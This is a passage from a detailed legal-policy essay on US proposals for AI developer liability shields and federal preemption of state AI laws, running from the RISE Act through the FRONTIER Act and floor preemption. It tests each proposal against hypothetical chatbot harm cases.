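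Danza would find it even harder to win, because a celebrity suing for defamation must prove actual malice. A user who had just asked for a lie would be unlikely to mistake the answer for fact. OpenAI won *Walters* on similar grounds without any shield. AI companies have sold chatbots for several years with no settled protection from Section 230, so the prediction that they could not operate without it has been wrong so far.

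The better argument for a shield is that it is expensive for developers to prove they were careful. A jury usually decides whether care was reasonable, and it hears the case only after discovery. In a letter to Senate leaders, the R Street Institute (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others borrowed a judge's phrase for this problem, "death by ten thousand duck-bites." Some product liability rules also hold manufacturers liable even when they were careful.

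However, a shield would reduce litigation costs only if a judge could check its conditions quickly, for instance by looking up whether a company published a document. Miers thinks it is hard to justify liability where a company had "reasonable safeguards" and the user deliberately got around them. A shield with that condition would still require deciding whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the question a jury would answer in a negligence case.

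### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a conditional shield in her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. The bill would create a safe harbor, a liability shield that a company earns by meeting stated conditions. It would protect AI developers when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. A company that sells someone else's model under its own brand would also count as a developer.

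The bill's shield covers civil liability for "errors," which include false or incomplete output of a kind that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm," and failures of the product to work as claimed. This definition is odd if the worry is unpredictable output. Negligence law already excuses most harm that nobody could foresee, so the bill would mainly excuse harm that a developer could have foreseen.

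To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The model card covers training data sources, test results, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact a trade secret only if it is unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

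After releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure, the developer has 30 days to update these documents. A developer that misses the deadline loses the shield only if the delay causes a later injury. The shield does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, or state-law claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or non-professional use. Like Section 230, the RISE Act preempts state law only as far as its shield extends.

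The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis (2025) denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity for AI" and stressed that professionals must still verify what the AI tells them. That reasoning holds when the professional could have caught the mistake, because the client can sue for malpractice. But if a careful doctor relies on a tool and reasonably misses its error, the patient has no malpractice claim and, if the developer completed the required paperwork, no claim against the developer either.

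The conditions also reward disclosure more than safety. A developer that documents that its model confuses two drugs can keep the shield without fixing the problem, unless a court finds it reckless to leave the problem unfixed.

The RISE Act would not stop the negligence suit over the chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because the injured user consulted the chatbot directly, with no professional involved. If a doctor had passed on the chatbot's advice to a patient, the developer could claim the shield. A state statute on testing and incident reports would stay in force, because the bill deals only with liability for errors. The shield also would not block the suit by the victim of the fake cure, because the swindler is not providing professional services to a client.

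Section 230's main protection has no comparable conditions. AOL defeated Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit without having to publish anything or respond to his complaints. An earned safe harbor gives the public something in return, but it also gives the parties more to dispute. Congress took this approach to copyright in 1998, protecting websites that meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing material after a complaint. Viacom sued YouTube in 2007, and the companies argued for seven years over whether YouTube had met those conditions, then settled.

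Under the RISE Act, a plaintiff could likewise dispute whether a developer's documents were complete or its conduct reckless, and would want discovery on both. The bill also makes developers "immune from civil liability," not immune from suit, so a developer that lost an early motion would probably have no automatic right to appeal before trial. The bill therefore offers less protection from litigation costs than its wording suggests.

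The American Institute of Physics' page on the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction on June 12, 2025.

### The White House clause and the problem of misuse

The RISE Act's protection depends on who uses the model. In March 2026 the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended basing protection on who broke the law instead. Congress would forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models."

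The proposal sets no conditions, and it covers developers but not deployers, the companies or people that put a model to use. It does not define "penalize," which might mean only fines or might include damages in a private lawsuit. The law firm Alston & Bird finds it unclear how much state law the clause would preempt.

The framework's exceptions make it harder to interpret. States could still enforce generally applicable laws "against AI developers and users," including laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. If a state sued a developer under its ordinary consumer protection law because the developer's customer had committed fraud, one passage would allow the case and another might forbid it.

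The clause rests on the familiar idea that the maker of a crowbar does not owe damages to burglary victims, although the law often expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, uses California's SB 243 to illustrate the difficulty. That 2025 law requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to have a protocol for users in crisis, make certain disclosures, and prevent sexually explicit content involving minors.

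An operator with no crisis protocol violates SB 243 whatever its users do, so Tran expects a specific rule like this one to survive. A simpler reason is that talking about suicide is not a crime, so the White House clause would not apply.

A broader duty is more vulnerable. A state might require developers of image generators to keep improving their safeguards as users learn to evade them. If someone defeats a filter and makes illegal sexual images of a classmate, the state might fine the developer. The state would describe the fine as a penalty for a weak filter, and the developer would reply that the filter mattered only because a user committed a crime. Both descriptions are accurate, since the filter was meant to prevent that crime.

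Tran thinks courts can probably resolve such disputes with existing rules on defective design and foreseeable misuse, but expects the clause to affect legislatures sooner. States that fear preemption may pass only narrow mandates, which could make their laws clearer or leave new harms unaddressed. Tran is less convincing in treating *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as a clear finding of a design defect, because the judge had only allowed the claim to proceed.

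In the chatbot example, the clause would not stop the injured user's suit, because no third party did anything unlawful. It wouldn't block the state's testing statute either, though other parts of the framework might. It would matter most to the victim of the fake cure, because if "penalize" includes damages, the developer could defeat that suit even if its model wrote the entire sales pitch. Under Section 230, the result depends heavily on who wrote the pitch. The White House clause would also cover misuse that has little to do with publishing, such as using a model to write malware and then attacking a hospital with it.

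### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded companies that train "frontier" models from liability for "critical harms." Frontier models were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost of over $100 million. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

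To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments. A developer with such a protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose AI or let a federal agency test its models. The shield did not cover harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

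The threshold is strange because a developer whose carelessness contributed to 99 deaths would face ordinary lawsuits, while one more death could bring it within the shield. A limit on catastrophic liability can be defensible, since a single disaster may cost more than any company can pay. But SB 3444 had no compensation fund. When Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, it also required insurance and provided public money for victims.

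OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. An Anthropic lobbyist called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." OpenAI told Wired that it liked the bill's approach because it reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically imposes liability for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault, so a shield that only intent or recklessness can defeat sets a very low bar. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called it "pretty indefensible" to offer near-total protection in exchange for such weak requirements.

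The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page on *SB3444* (2026). In the same session, the state enacted SB 315, which requires safety disclosures and independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state can enforce SB 315; McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it gives individuals no right to sue.

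### Bills to rule out Section 230

On the other side, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. In a statement from his office (2023), Hawley warned against making "the same mistakes" with generative AI that lawmakers had made with Big Tech and Section 230.

The bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), is less than a page long. It would stop online services from using Section 230's main protection whenever the conduct behind a lawsuit or prosecution "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. It sets no conditions for companies to meet, and its one exception preserves the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

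The bill creates no new right to sue, although Hawley's office claimed that it would empower injured people to sue. A plaintiff would still have to prove a claim under some other law, such as negligence. In the chatbot example, the bill would mostly confirm what courts would probably decide anyway about words the model composed.

The R Street coalition objected mainly to the word "involves." It argued that a social network could lose protection for all its users' posts because it offered autocomplete or used AI to moderate content. This is partly right. If an AI system reviewed a defamatory post and left it up, a plaintiff could plausibly argue that the bill applied, even though a person wrote every word. But if a network only offers a chatbot on another page, it is hard to see how hosting a human's post "involves" that chatbot.

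The letter also pointed out a drafting problem in the bill, which would remove Section 230 protection from services but not from users. A user who tricked a chatbot into libeling someone and then reposted the result might keep a defense that the developer had lost. A narrower bill could have removed protection only where a company's own AI wrote the unlawful part of the content. Judge Seeborg reached roughly that result in *Bouck* under the existing statute.

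In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected (Washington Examiner, 2023, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*), and the bill died when that Congress ended.

Hawley's later bills would put new duties on AI companies. In September 2025 he and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and a defective, unreasonably dangerous product.

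Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue under the bill, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. They would have four years to sue, and suits filed after enactment could cover earlier injuries. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent. The bill's preemption clause, quoted in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, displaces state law "only where State law conflicts with" the federal rules. The bill has not advanced beyond introduction.

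Hawley has had more success with the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves. The bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley (2026). Section 230 would not block the bill's penalties because it does not limit federal criminal law.

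### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose last-minute opposition helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a draft in March 2026 that addressed AI liability, Section 230 and state law together. She presented it as an alternative to "AI amnesty" in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The nearly 300-page draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft also incorporates the Durbin-Hawley product liability bill and Senator Lindsey Graham's proposal to end Section 230 two years after enactment.

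Under the draft bill described in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026), developers would face claims for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Plaintiffs who claim a product's design was defective must often show that a safer design was possible, but the draft waives this requirement where the design was "manifestly unreasonable." Deployers that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if they had developed it. Companies could not avoid liability through contract terms that waive users' rights.

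Ending Section 230 would affect the whole internet, but chatbots less than most of it. The draft would take away a website's defense for hosting a fake-cure advertisement written by a swindler, while a developer whose model composed dangerous advice probably has no Section 230 defense to lose. The draft would also remove Section 230's preemption clause, so states could revive laws like California's AB 2655, on deceptive election content, and platforms would have to challenge them on other grounds, mainly the First Amendment. The problem that Cox and Wyden set out to solve in 1996 could also return.

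Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook," but her draft would leave much of state law in place. Its savings clause protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." Her failed compromise with Cruz had similar wording, but the new clause drops its undue burden test. The sections on children use floor preemption, which lets states give greater protection, while the section on digital replicas of people's voices and faces would displace many state claims. Barnes & Thornburg warns companies not to assume they can stop complying with state AI laws.

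Blackburn had not introduced the bill when her office published *Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) on April 22. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were considering another draft with a duty of care for AI companies, this time paired with an override of state AI laws.

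## Federal preemption measures of 2026

After the Senate rejected the House's bare ban on state AI laws, the Trump administration tried to restrain the states by executive action, while members of Congress drafted bills that would preempt some state laws and impose federal duties on AI developers instead. These duties distinguish the bills from Section 230, which in 1996 took away legal claims and required almost nothing of online services in return.

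Early in 2026, as Section 230's thirtieth anniversary approached, 28 organizations sent the Senate a letter opposing preemption of state AI laws. MacKenzie reports in *On Section 230 Anniversary, Coalition Warns Against AI Law Preemption* that they warned broad preemption would "recreate the same dynamics that followed the passage of Section 230." The letter complained that injured families would have no remedy in court and that states would lose the power to protect people, although a bill can address one of these complaints without addressing the other.

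### Preemption without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge states' AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over after they have paid to build their networks. That money comes from the $42 billion program that Cruz had tried to use as leverage in the Senate.

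Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, and the order does not declare any state law void. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. States could also challenge the funding condition, since Congress controls spending. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authorization from Congress.

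Colorado's 2024 AI Act looked like the first big test. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies on notifying consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

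The lawsuits may not have been the only cause, because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original act in 2025. Still, a state that faces two lawsuits and the loss of grants may decide that a law isn't worth defending, even if it would probably win. The administration has also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

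On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Under a theory the executive order had outlined, such a conflict might arise if a state made a developer alter a model's truthful output, because the developer could not do so and also obey the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices.

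EPIC answered that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." This is slightly too broad, because a valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state law. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and judges need not defer to it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the FDA's stated view that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits. It is also hard to see how Colorado's law conflicts with federal law, since a law against discriminatory hiring software doesn't ordinarily require anyone to lie.

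EPIC's objection does not apply to Section 230 because Congress passed that law, and the Supremacy Clause places acts of Congress above state law. When X Corp. and Rumble challenged California's AB 2655, the judge only had to decide whether the state law was inconsistent with Section 230.

Until a court accepts the administration's theories, they change little for the developer of the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The injured user and the victim of the fake cure can both still sue the developer. The state can still enforce its statute on testing and incident reports, though it may lose some broadband funding.

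In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute setting a "minimally burdensome national standard," in the same framework that contained the clause on third-party misuse. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the plan as broad preemption combined with "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies. The plan makes an exception for generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence suits should survive. A commentary in Lawfare pointed out that child safety laws written specifically for AI might not survive, because states might keep only general laws that also apply to AI.

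### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" means what a developer does before deployment.

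In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, to count as catastrophic, a risk would have to threaten more than 50 people with death or injury, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Federally licensed auditors would check each large developer twice a year. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

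California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal version would be stronger because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what companies publish. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory description of its practices. But he also finds that the draft is unclear about what happens when an auditor judges a developer's safeguards inadequate.

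The draft is much clearer about lawsuits than the moratorium was. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft preserves common-law remedies, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says these include product liability claims. The injured user and the victim of the fake cure could both sue the developer if state law gave them a claim.

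The new federal duties would still pose some risk to plaintiffs. Under the statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), meeting federal car safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless voted five to four to bar a suit over a missing airbag, because a federal regulation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal rule gave it a choice of safeguards and a jury later found its choice careless. Developers could not have made this argument under the moratorium, because it came with no federal rules.

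Under the draft, states could not require companies to test models before release, Insurance Journal reports, so the state statute on testing and incident reports would lose at least its testing requirement. The duty to report incidents after release might survive because it concerns models already in use, although Trahan's office expects the draft to preempt state frontier AI laws that include such duties.

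The federal duties would not fill this gap because they deal with catastrophes, and a chatbot that gives many people bad medical advice, one at a time, may never cause a single incident large enough to count. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers of all sizes publish summaries of their training data, but its own disclosure duties would apply only to frontier developers. It would replace part of California's watermarking law with voluntary standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which the draft does not do.

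The scope of the draft's preemption is also uncertain. DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots to survive. Bullock is less confident, because he thinks courts would look at what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, an Idaho law on chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement law too, even though that law is mild.

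The sponsors wrote that AI's risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but harmful overall, mainly because it would block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029.

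The three-year limit better addresses Carson's complaint that Section 230 left the law "frozen." Under this draft, states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the preemption, whereas Section 230's preemption continues until Congress changes it. But the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, so even critics of preemption might feel pressure to renew the whole package.

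### The FRONTIER Act

Bullock had written that he would accept states giving up their laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects. The same sponsors came much closer to that with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced on July 23. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits of how developers handle it, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

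If "new" means obligations that states adopt after the bill passes, California's existing law would survive, although the sponsors say the bill targets it.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state could easily exercise. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day.

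The savings clause protects generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own use of AI. Unlike the June draft, it does not mention the common law. The omission could matter because Section 9(b) covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement," and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court held that "requirement" in the medical device statute included duties under tort law. A developer might argue that a lawsuit over its failure to warn of a catastrophic danger would impose a disclosure requirement. The argument should usually fail, because negligence law is generally applicable, but Congress could prevent it by restoring the June draft's reference to the common law.

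None of this affects the injured user's suit over medical advice or the suit by the victim of the fake cure, since neither depends on a duty to disclose catastrophic risk, arrange an audit or report to the government. The bill would split the state statute on testing and incident reports in the opposite way from the June draft. A state could require a developer to test its own chatbot for dangerous medical advice, because such testing falls outside the three preempted areas, but it might not be able to require incident reports. The bill ties disclosures and audits to catastrophic risk, but its definition of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation" in an AI model. Read literally, that definition blocks state reporting rules for ordinary injuries, even though the federal duty covers only critical incidents involving frontier models. A court might read it more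 narrowly, because the paragraph's heading refers to "frontier AI." If the user were a child, the exception for minors would probably save the state's rule even under the literal reading.

The FRONTIER Act contains a liability shield for auditors. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would have broad immunity from suit, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The June draft also protected them. Bullock warned, in discussing Illinois's law, that auditors chosen and paid by AI companies will compete to cause those companies the least trouble. Fear of lawsuits gives auditors one reason to be strict, and under this bill the threat of losing a federal license would largely have to replace it.

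Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, praised the FRONTIER Act's "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged an improvement but objected that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

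The coalition's warning about another Section 230 does not apply well to this bill. Injured people could still sue developers, and states could still regulate deepfakes, workplace surveillance and chatbots for children, although rules on developers' incident reports would be in doubt. The objection still has some merit because Section 9 has no expiration date. If the federal duties proved too weak, states could not strengthen them in the three areas until Congress acted again.

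### A federal floor

On November 19, Trahan proposed to remove that obstacle through floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. In the chatbot example, the state could enforce its testing and reporting rules as long as they gave more protection than federal law. Both lawsuits could also proceed, since a right to damages adds to the protection federal law provides. Section 230, by contrast, mostly displaces state laws that would give injured people more protection.

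A floor would give the technology industry much less of what it wants from preemption, because a developer that sells nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. The industry favors a single national rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, represents its side in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Courts would also need a way to compare how protective laws are. Suppose federal law gives all frontier developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state law gives them three days but exempts half of them. It is hard to say which law is more protective. Congress could reduce such disputes by telling courts to compare individual requirements instead of whole statutes.

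### The Senate draft and the midterms

The Senate negotiators drafting a duty of care for AI companies were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan, their September draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

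They had published no text by mid-September, so the effect on tort claims was unknown. Much would depend on the savings clause. If the draft overrode state common law and only the government could enforce the new duty, injured people would lose claims they have now. If the savings clause preserved common-law remedies, a plaintiff might use a developer's breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence. A duty limited to catastrophes would do little for the user who received bad medical advice. The state's testing statute would be at risk if the draft overrode state AI laws in general.

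The November midterms changed who will negotiate the final terms. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and predicts that the result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce their bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

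A bill with floor preemption should have an easier path through a Democratic House. It would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the signature of a president who asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard and created a task force to sue the states. Without a new statute, the task force can continue its work, and states can keep passing and enforcing AI laws unless a court stops them.
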